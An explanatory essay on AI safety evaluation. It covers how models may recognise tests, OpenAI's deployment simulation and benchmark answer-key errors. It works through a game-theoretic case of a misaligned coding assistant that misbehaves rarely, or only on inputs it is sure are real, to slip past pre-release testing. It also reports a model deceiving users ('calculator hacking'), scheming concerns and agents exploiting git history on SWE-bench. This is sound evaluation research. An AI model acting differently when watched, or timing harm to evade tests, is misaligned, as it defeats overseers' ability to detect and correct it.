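Random draws do not help if every item in the test distribution looks like a test. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 10% of real situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of an evaluator's items. The evaluator will measure a rate of harmful actions of

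(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%

A test with 100 items should produce about two harmful actions, and one with 10,000 items about 200. The larger test gives a more precise estimate, but it still estimates the wrong rate. New secret items written in the same style would also give 2%.

Randomness can be useful if the test distribution includes several styles. Suppose the model recognizes 80% of items in one style and 20% in another. Its measured rates of harmful action would then be 2% and 8%. With 1,000 items in each style, this gap is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator would also have to make the situations equally tempting in both styles, or the situations themselves could explain the difference. If the model recognized both styles equally well, the comparison would show no gap.

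Secrecy keeps developers from training on particular scenarios and may slow the spread of knowledge about an evaluator's style. It does not remove clues in the scenario itself. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI advises that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test. A model can recognize a scenario with such a flaw the first time it is used, even if the evaluator has kept it secret.

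Good behavior on a test the model may have recognized is therefore weak evidence of alignment, even if the model never mentioned being tested. Bad behavior deserves more weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also wrote that a real person was simulated.

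## Tests that look like ordinary use

A model cannot recognize a test that looks exactly like real use, however good it becomes at spotting artificial ones. If evaluators could build tests that realistic, the premise that models do not recognize unseen tests would hold. Game theorists have worked out how much evaluators would gain from such tests, and OpenAI has come close to building them for ordinary chat.

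### What a perfect disguise would achieve

Kovarik and colleagues analyze a hypothetical case. A company has built a coding assistant and worries that it will write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no holes. Customers then use the assistant 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means it has the goal of writing insecure code for customers.

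The simplest analysis assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1% of inputs, like a faulty machine. Such an assistant would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a pass would be almost conclusive evidence that the assistant is aligned.

A pass is much weaker evidence of alignment if the assistant can choose when to misbehave. A misaligned assistant that always knows whether an input is a test will comply in all 1,000 tests and misbehave in all 10,000 uses. An aligned assistant would pass too, so the company should still think the chance of misalignment is 50%. The tests would show some of the assistant's abilities, however, since it cannot fake an ability it lacks, though it could hide others.

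Now suppose the tests match real use so well that the assistant can never tell them apart. It then has to misbehave with the same probability, p, on every input. If it gains 1 from each harmful act in real use and nothing from anything else, its expected gain is

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The first part is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the number of harmful acts after release. If p is high, the assistant will fail a test, and if p is zero, it gains nothing. Its best choice is p = 1/1,001, or about one input in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it commits about ten harmful acts. If an assistant passes, the company should lower its estimate of the chance that it is misaligned from 50% to 27%.

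Running more tests would reduce the harm but hardly change the 37%, because the assistant would compensate by misbehaving less often. With 10,000 tests, it would misbehave on about one input in 10,000 and commit about one harmful act after release. The extra tests deter misbehavior, much as random inspections deter people from breaking rules.

### Why forgetting matters

In game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew or did. The assistant in the example has imperfect recall because, once customers are using it, it cannot remember that the tests are over. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) lists this kind of case as one use of the concept, since an AI agent may have to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in simulation. Language models are often in this position already, because a new conversation normally starts with no memory of earlier ones.

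Forgetting also explains why the assistant randomizes. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that an agent that remembers everything and has no opponent never needs to randomize, because it can pick the best action at each step. An assistant that cannot tell the steps apart can't do this. It would get caught if it always misbehaved and gain nothing if it never did, so it does best by misbehaving occasionally.

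The theory behind the example comes from *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which considers an evaluator who can't punish an AI system or limit what it can do, but can test it without letting it know whether a task is real. If the evaluator commits to a testing policy in advance, enough tests will screen out a misaligned system or deter it from misbehaving, as reliably as the evaluator likes. Without that commitment, testing helps only if the system has imperfect recall.

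Small differences in a system's preferences can determine whether tests screen or deter. Suppose a harmful act is worth 1 to the coding assistant and complying with a real customer is worth 0.01. By Kovarik and colleagues' formula, it will never misbehave, because it would lose 10,000 small gains by failing a test. But if complying is worth −0.01, it would rather not be released than be released and comply. It will then misbehave on about 1.1% of inputs and have a 1 in 57,000 chance of passing. An evaluator will rarely know a model's preferences this precisely, so the 37% is best read as an illustration.

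### Signs that no test can copy

Real use often contains clues that are hard to fake. The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* describes a hypothetical AI system that estimates what it would cost someone to stage its situation. A single coding question costs almost nothing to stage, but a month of work on a company's live systems, with real customers and payments, would cost a great deal.

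Even the date can help a system tell a test from ordinary use. Kovarik and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them several months after a software update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

Kovarik and colleagues analyze such clues with a model from an appendix to the paper by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen. In this model, each input contains a conclusive sign that it is a test, a conclusive sign that it is real, or no information. A misaligned assistant complies whenever it sees a sign of a test and misbehaves whenever it sees a sign of real use. Its behavior on the remaining inputs depends on how common the signs are. The table applies this model to the coding assistant, with invented frequencies.

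| What the assistant can recognize | Misbehavior when there is no sign | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 90% of tests, but no real uses | 1% | 37% | 100 |
| 1% of real uses, but no tests | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Everything | Does not arise | 100% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the 900 tests that the assistant recognizes are wasted, and the company would do as well with 100 tests it doesn't recognize. The third row is worse for the company. The assistant waits for the 1% of uses that are certainly real and never takes a risk in a test, so the company learns nothing however many tests it runs.

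Extra tests can make a misaligned assistant less likely to fail. If only 0.05% of real uses contain a conclusive sign that they aren't tests, an assistant that faces 1,000 tests will take some risks and fail 39% of the time. With 2,000 tests, those risks are no longer worthwhile, so it misbehaves only when it sees such a sign and always passes. The company still benefits a little, because the harmful acts after release fall from ten to five.

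Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen also found that tests can still screen out misaligned systems when those systems have partial information about whether a task is real. This differs from the previous result probably because partial information leaves the system some doubt, while the clues in the earlier case leave none. An assistant that is 95% sure an input is real still takes a risk by misbehaving.

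Evaluators can copy more of the real world into their tests, or remove the signs that distinguish real use from a test. For example, a company could hide the date from its assistant and cut off its web access, but that would make the assistant less useful. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* considers restrictions of this kind, along with asking the AI not to probe its surroundings too hard and inspecting its internal workings. It recommends trying these measures, with doubts about whether they solve the problem, and concludes that tests before release cannot by themselves close the gap between testing and real use.

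Kovarik and colleagues note that more capable AI systems will be better both at writing realistic tests and at telling them from reality, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster. Computer security already has a similar contest. Antivirus companies set up decoy computers called honeypots, virus writers design their programs to avoid them, and the companies build more convincing decoys.

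### Two generous assumptions

The figure of ten harmful acts assumes that a single failure blocks the release. A real company would find this rule hard to follow, because aligned assistants make mistakes too. An assistant that accidentally writes insecure code on one in 1,000 inputs would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of the 1,000 tests. If the company forgives a few failures for this reason, a misaligned assistant could also fail a few tests and still be released.

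The model also assumes that the evaluator recognizes harm when it occurs. If the company notices only half of the security holes, the assistant can misbehave twice as often with the same 37% chance of passing, and it will commit about 20 harmful acts after release. If the company never notices a certain kind of hole, the assistant can write it every time, in tests and in real use. Kovarik and colleagues add this possibility to their model and warn against concluding that enough tests can make the harm as small as desired.

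Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. It argues that a developer who searches hard for inputs on which a model behaves very badly could plausibly find strong evidence that the model is scheming, but that finding no such inputs would not be very strong evidence that it isn't.

### Replaying real conversations

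The most direct way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI do this with a method called deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and another language model, the grader, counts the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecasts.

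The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to deceiving the user about tools. They settled these forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts varied in quality, as these examples show:

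| Kind of misbehavior | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm content | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low, mainly because the simulation software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. Without such differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

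The simulation was best at predicting large changes, which are the ones a safety team most needs to know about. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual test in seven. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model worked about as well as the simulation overall, because many of the rates had barely changed. But the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in eight of the 11 categories with large changes.

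### How well the replays pass for real use

The simulation also removed most of the clues that make ordinary tests recognizable. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test, or considered how someone might grade or monitor it.

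| | Classified as a test | Mentioned an alignment test | Considered grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| OpenAI's scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |

Private tests were as easy to spot as public ones. The copy of GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from two private sets OpenAI uses to measure ability, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style wording. This is good evidence that keeping a test's items secret does not stop a model from recognizing it as a test.

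The simulation's figures are less conclusive than they look, because the copy only had to distinguish tests from real use, not replayed chats from live ones. A replayed conversation usually contains earlier replies by an older model. A new model that can recognize its own style might detect that it didn't write them.

The rule that one failure blocks release also does not apply to the simulation. The researchers found some misbehavior in every model they studied, and OpenAI released them all. A misaligned model could therefore misbehave about as often as a well-meaning but fallible one without standing out, unless the grader could tell deliberate harm from a mistake. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing in future models.

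### Rare harms and agents

A random sample of conversations is unlikely to include a very rare failure. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one example, and raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million. If people had a billion conversations with the model, the failure would occur about 100 times. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably find new kinds of misbehavior only if they occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies.

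Evaluators could look for rare failures by replaying more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimated failure rate because those conversations are overrepresented. This method would still miss dangers that come from a new ability. If earlier models could not do a task, users may seldom have asked for it, so the old conversations would give the new model few chances to misuse the ability.

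Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to other programs, and each answer depends on the state of the files at that moment. Running an untested agent on the real systems would risk the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the answers. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent. Another model saw the earlier part of each session with both the real and simulated endings, and had to pick the real one. At first, this model mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the original session, a database of past answers, and read-only access to network services. The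 error rate rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

This is an impressive result, but the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable agent might notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. The simulator also only had to imitate the final turn of each session. If it had to imitate days of work, one implausible answer could reveal the simulation, and the agent might look for such an answer by checking the same fact in two ways.

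### Whose conversations outsiders can use

In deployment simulation, the developer has the test items and the outside evaluator does not, which reverses the usual secrecy problem. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed names and other identifying details. Except in the coding agent experiment, it left out business accounts, temporary chats, chats with attached files, and everything sent through its API, so the forecasts may be wrong for those uses.

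Outsiders can try the same method on public data. Williams and colleagues tested it with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that participants had agreed to make public. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, while guessing would have been right half the time. Outside evaluators also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and other misaligned behavior was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

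WildChat is public, so developers can train on it, and an outside evaluator who relied on it would face the same contamination risk as with any public benchmark. An evaluator could instead ask the developer to run the simulation on private conversations inside a secure enclave and release only the rates. This would be what Bucknall and colleagues call mutual privacy, in which the developer's data and the evaluator's methods both stay confidential. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to supply a fair sample of conversations.

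### Checks during real use

After a model is released, evaluators can check how it behaves in real use instead of simulating that use. OpenAI does this in the last step of its simulation, where it runs the graders on real conversations. An outside evaluator could also pose as an ordinary customer and send test prompts without notice.

Checks on real conversations can catch a misaligned assistant that waits until it is certain an input is real, which no test before release could do. Suppose reviewers read a random tenth of the coding assistant's work as it happens, and the company withdraws the assistant as soon as they find a harmful act. An assistant that would otherwise commit 100 harmful acts would commit about ten before being withdrawn, or about 63 if the reviewers read only 1% of its work. The company can announce the percentage but should not reveal which conversations the reviewers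 will read.

The drawback is that reviewers find harm only after it has happened. That may be tolerable for ten insecure programs, but not for one successful attack on a power grid. Reviewers also have to read people's private conversations, or let a program read them, and some business customers pay for a service that keeps no records to review. If a model could identify those customers, it could misbehave in their work without a reviewer finding out.

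An evaluator who poses as a customer avoids the privacy problem, because the conversations are the evaluator's own. But the prompts still have to look real, and the developer's abuse detection may block the account. A new round of tests makes sense after the system changes. UK AISI has suggested testing again when a developer significantly updates a model or connects it to a new tool such as web search.

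Waiting until public release to test a model may also be too late, because the developer's staff use it first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use could cause unacceptable harm, and that even storing a powerful model creates a risk of theft. METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier in development.

### Testing throughout development

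Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators examine how a developer trained a model as well as the finished product, because a model might reveal its aims before it learns to hide them. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody can understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier versions of the model may not meet one of these conditions. Apollo thinks scheming would likely be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain.

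The proposal has three levels, each usually requiring more sensitive information than the one before. Evaluators could test intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. They could inspect the training data, including the tasks the model practiced and the rewards it received. They could also review the developer's record of what went wrong during training and how its staff responded.

Each level poses a different access problem. To test checkpoints, evaluators need the models' raw reasoning, which a competitor could use in bulk to train a copy. Apollo suggests keeping this material on the developer's computers and limiting how much evaluators can take out. That would not protect a secret that fits in a few sentences, such as a new training method, because evaluators cannot unlearn it, so Apollo falls back on non-disclosure agreements for these secrets. Developers should find it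 easiest to share their records of decisions, which they could partly black out, but researchers do not yet know which decisions should cause concern.

Testing checkpoints also uses up secret tests quickly. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator gives a fixed set of tests to the developer, who runs them and returns the results, so the tests are no longer secret from the developer. A developer who sees a bad result may change the training and test again. Apollo warns that each change can be reasonable while the whole series amounts to training the model to look good. An evaluator could reduce this danger by reserving some tests for the final model and withholding both the items and the detailed results from the developer.

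Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The last two questions are about real use, so a disguised test could not answer them.

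Evaluators' access is already in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, so Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

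### How realism changes what evaluators need to hide

OpenAI probably lost very little by publishing its method for deployment simulation. A model that has read the paper still cannot tell which conversations are replays. The paper may even improve the model's behavior by making it less certain that any given conversation is real. In the coding example, that uncertainty reduces the harmful acts from 10,000 to ten.

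It is less clear whether evaluators should publish the number of tests. If a misaligned assistant expects 100 tests but faces 1,000, it will misbehave so often that it has only a 1 in 21,000 chance of passing. If it expects 10,000, it will pass about 90% of the time but commit only about one harmful act after release. Hiding the number improves detection only if the assistant guesses too low, and evaluators cannot control the guess.

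Developers have the items in a deployment simulation, but they gain little by preparing for them. The items are a random sample of what users ask, so a model trained to behave well on all such conversations would mostly behave well in real use. The grader, like AILuminate's scoring program, is easier to exploit, so an outside evaluator should keep the grader's exact instructions secret even if the rest of the method is public.

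By contrast, secrecy alone can't protect an artificial behavior test, because a model that recognizes its style can behave well even on items that nobody has leaked. In the example where the assistant recognized 900 of the 1,000 tests, those 900 were worthless however secret they were. Making 100 of them realistic would halve the harmful acts after release, from 100 to 50.

Capability tests can be artificial and still benefit from secrecy. A biology question measures a model's knowledge even if the model detects that it is being tested, as long as it answers as well as it can and has not memorized the answer. Evaluators with limited resources should therefore prioritize secrecy for capability tests and realism for tests of behavior.

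## What secrecy costs in errors and repeatability

A capability test needs a correct answer key as well as secrecy, but keeping the key secret leaves fewer people to check it for errors. The fifth premise of the argument for secret, randomized testing is that the benefits outweigh such drawbacks. Some of these drawbacks come from secrecy and others from randomness, and they have different remedies.

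### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, in January 2025. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to read scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to review the exam's 321 text-only questions on chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while about 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

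The exam's makers then ran their own check, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when only one reviewer checked each question, so some of the errors FutureHouse counted were probably reviewers' mistakes. Phan and colleagues also offered a bounty for finding errors and started an updated version of the exam.

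Even 18% is a lot, and the way the makers chose questions helps explain it. They wanted questions that leading models could not answer, and a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models fail all 50 but only a fifth of the 950 sound ones. The makers would keep 240 questions, and 21% of them would have wrong answers, compared with 5% of the submissions. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities apply the same filter when they look for questions just beyond current models' abilities.

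*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and listing 689 as uncertain. One faulty question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked what share of the draft the larger model would accept if both models were the same. In theory the share is exactly 100%, but the official answer was less than 100%, because the chip can use different calculation routines for drafting and checking, which give slightly different results.

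After the corrections, the scores of seven leading models rose by between 7.8 and 11.5 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33.4% to 43.3%. No model overtook another, so the errors did little harm to the ranking. They would matter much more in a test of dangerous capability with a fixed threshold, because wrong answer keys, unlike leaked questions, make a model look less dangerous than it is. If a developer had set the threshold at 40%, GPT-5.2 would have been below it before the corrections and above it afterward.

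The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because Zhai and colleagues used several leading models to help find and repair faulty questions. A correction that favors the answer models usually give will raise their scores even if it is wrong. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks where a model's answer had been marked wrong, and decided whether the benchmark, the grading or the model was at fault. When two students reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review settled it.

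People were still finding new errors 20 months after the exam's release. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check whether developers have trained on the public ones. If they wrote and reviewed the private questions the same way, that set probably contains errors at a similar rate, but outsiders cannot look for them.

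### A loophole in SWE-bench

Faults in a test can also raise scores. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a copy of a software project from before a programmer fixed a bug. NIST describes how users discovered in 2025 that agents were learning about later versions of the code by searching the project's git history, the record of changes to its files. CAISI points out that outsiders could assess how much this loophole had affected the results because the benchmark's makers had published full transcripts of the runs on their leaderboard.

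Researchers later found the same fault in two related benchmarks. Both provide public containers, which are ready-made copies of the test environment, so researchers could remove the later history and rerun the models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) did this for SWE-Bench Pro, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did it for SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Benchmark | Model | Fall in score without the later history |
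|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 points |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the loophole raised scores far more for agents instructed to inspect the git history. With that instruction, two Qwen models gained 17 and 21 points from it. A loophole that few models use today could therefore distort results badly once models, or the people who instruct them, learn to look for it.

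Public records can also clear a developer of suspicion. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) compared public submissions with the original programmers' fixes. The average submission to SWE-bench Verified reproduced about 7% of the 500 fixes exactly, but one appeared to reproduce 79%. Its file contained 2,236 answers instead of 500. Only 16 of the 500 that counted matched exactly, and the extra answers were probably reference solutions that someone had uploaded by mistake.

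Other researchers can use published records to answer questions that the evaluator never asked. METR (2026) paid software project maintainers to review solutions by five models from Epoch AI's public SWE-bench runs. It found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the solutions that passed the automatic checks.

Evaluators can find faults in their own private tests, as CAISI did when it searched its records for cheating, but they have fewer people to look. If each reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a fault, three staff members together have a 27% chance of finding it, while 30 outsiders have a 96% chance. This assumes the reviewers work independently and 30 outsiders take an interest. Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench are among the most popular AI benchmarks, but an obscure public test may get no more scrutiny than a private one.

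### New York's test-disclosure law

Exam organizers had the same argument about secrecy in the 1970s. The consumer activist Ralph Nader and others claimed that American college admission exams were racially biased, and called on ETS, which ran many of them, to release more information. Their campaign led to "truth-in-testing" laws in several states, according to Education Week's *Charges Traded Over Call for S.A.T.'s Abolition* (1985). New York passed its law in 1979. It required publishers to let candidates obtain the scored questions, their own answers and the official answers, according to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*.

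The law soon exposed errors. In October 1980, about 830,000 high school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question showed two pyramids, one with four faces and one with five, and asked how many faces would be exposed if they were joined at a matching triangular face. The official answer was seven, because the pyramids together have nine faces and joining them hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. He saw that in two places a face of one pyramid would line up with a face of the other to form a single flat surface. TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reports that he built a model to prove it.

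ETS accepted Lowen's answer in March 1981 and raised almost 250,000 scores, at a cost of $110,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. A Harvard graduate student then showed that eight was also correct if one pyramid went inside the other. ETS agreed with the mathematics but refused to change the scores again, saying the exam was not for graduate students. Publishing a test lets people challenge its answers, but someone still has to decide whether each challenge is right.

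ETS would probably not have found the mistake without help. The journalist David Owen describes an ETS test review in which the reviewer simply answered each question and commented on any that seemed to need improvement. In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) analyzed the answers of almost all 830,000 students and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the error. Such analysis can flag a question that strong students get wrong more often than weak ones, but it will miss one on which strong students make the same mistake as the examiners.

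Evaluators may have more success using AI models to find faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence in their answers was associated with whether a question was faulty. An evaluator could ask an expert to first check the secret questions on which several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer. This would still miss any mistake that the models share with the answer key.

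Students kept finding errors. In 1982, three New York students separately showed that the options for an SAT question did not include the correct answer. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that the College Board recalculated 300,000 scores and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results within ten days. According to Tes (1997), the next known mistake in the SAT came to light 15 years later, when a New Hampshire student found an algebra question with more than one possible answer. The gap suggests that few errors remained, though it could also mean that fewer people were looking.

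If AI developers see the answer key to a test of dangerous capability, they will probably dispute the answers that make their model look dangerous and say nothing about those that make it look safe. Students likewise have a reason to complain about a faulty question only if it lowers their marks. Evaluators therefore need reviewers who have no stake in the result.

The main objection to disclosure was its cost, because an exam organizer cannot safely reuse a question that candidates have taken home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Daniel in the examiners' den* mentions the argument that redesigning exams every year could make them too expensive for some students, including minority students whom disclosure was supposed to help. The New York law did not apply to ETS's exams in specific subjects. An AI safety institute that publishes a tenth of its 10,000 test questions each year has to write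 1,000 replacements, and for some subjects few people are qualified to write them.

### The cost of random draws

Random draws have a separate cost, which would be the same if every question were public. They make it harder to compare scores.

Suppose two models each pass about 90% of the items in a large pool, and an evaluator tests each model on 100 of them. Each score has a standard error of 3 points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. If the evaluator draws separate items for each model, the standard error of the difference between the scores is

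√(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042, or 4.2 points

If both models get the same 100 items, they will tend to fail the same ones. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.03² × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

At that correlation, the models' results differ on fewer than four of the 100 items. Most of the luck in the choice of items affects both models equally, so it cancels out when the evaluator compares them. If both models answer the same items, a gap of 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model gets a separate draw, the gap would have to exceed 8 points to rule out chance with the same confidence.

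The benefit of sharing items depends on how similar the models are:

| Correlation between the models' results | Standard error of the difference on 100 shared items | Items each model would need on separate draws for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 points | 200 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 points | 500 |

Readers of published results also need to know whether the models answered the same questions, even if they can't see the questions. In guidance published by the Canadian government, the AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may not be better. If the models answered separate questions, the 4-point gap is only 0.8 standard errors. If they answered the same questions and their results had a correlation of 0.8, the gap is about 1.8 standard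 errors, which is suggestive.

Giving each model its own random draw of test items doesn't reduce precision when an evaluator only has to decide whether a single model has crossed a threshold. The model's score has a standard error of 3 points whether or not other models get the same items. But random draws make that score harder to repeat. If a model scores 90 and an outsider tests it on a fresh draw, any score from 82 to 98 would be consistent with the first result.

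### Linking items and repeated draws

Exam organizers reduce this problem by putting some of the same questions in every version of an exam. These are called linking items. If two groups of students do equally well on the linking items but one group does worse on the rest, that group probably had a harder version. In the example with two models, including 20 linking items among the 100 would reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.2 to about 3.2 points, and including 50 would reduce it to about 2.4. To get these figures, the evaluator has to give more weight to the more precise part of the test. But linking items are in every draw, so they are the most likely to leak.

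An evaluator can also draw a set number of items from each level of difficulty. Suppose two models each take a 100-item test, and both pass 99% of the easy items, which make up four fifths of the pool, and 54% of the hard ones. A purely random draw might include 15 hard items for one model and 25 for the other. Drawing exactly 20 for each reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores from 4.2 to 3.4 points, without using any item twice. The evaluator has to know in advance which items are hard, and may misjudge which ones are hard for a new kind of model.

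Averaging several draws for each model also reduces the standard error. With five draws of 100 items, it falls to 1.9 points, the same as with 100 shared items. But a developer who controls the model's servers would then receive up to five times as many questions.

None of these methods corrects a wrong answer key. If 16% of the official answers in a pool are wrong, as in the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a random draw of 100 items will include 16 of those wrong answers on average. Averaging more draws makes the score more precise but does not remove this error.

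### What public safety tests make possible

Researchers use public tests to study how models fail as well as to rank them. Much of the evidence for secrecy comes from such tests. Schaeffer and colleagues could measure the effect of leaked questions because they could train models on MATH, and Zhang and colleagues needed GSM8K to compare with their private questions. If safety evaluators kept all their prompts secret, outsiders could not study why some prompts make a model suspect a test or find out which kinds of training reduce harmful answers.

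Public tests also help small developers. A company without its own red team can run a public safety test after every training run and read the answers its model got wrong. With a secret test, the company would get only a grade, perhaps months later, and might not know what to fix. An evaluator would still need new prompts to judge a model that had trained on the public ones.

Outsiders can also repeat a public test and discover that two evaluators ran it differently. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been giving models internet access on SWE-bench Verified while they had not. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. With a secret test, a difference like this could be mistaken for a difference between models.

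### Partial and delayed disclosure

An evaluator can get some of these benefits without publishing the whole test. The easiest step is to publish its methods. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to state what they are measuring, how they score it, which model version and settings they used, and how uncertain the results are. When evaluators cannot share transcripts, CAISI recommends describing how they ran the test and how they checked for cheating. Such details can help readers predict errors. Humanity's Last Exam sought questions that models failed and let reviewers spend only a few minutes on each. Anyone who knew this could have predicted a high error rate without seeing a question, though not which answers were wrong.

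Sample items let outsiders estimate the error rate. If an evaluator publishes 50 randomly chosen questions from a pool of 1,000 and experts find eight wrong answers, the error rate in the whole pool is probably between 8% and 29%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. The evaluator would know roughly how much further checking to do, though the sample does not identify the errors in the other 950 questions. The sample has to be random, since an evaluator that publishes only its best questions will make the test look better than it is.

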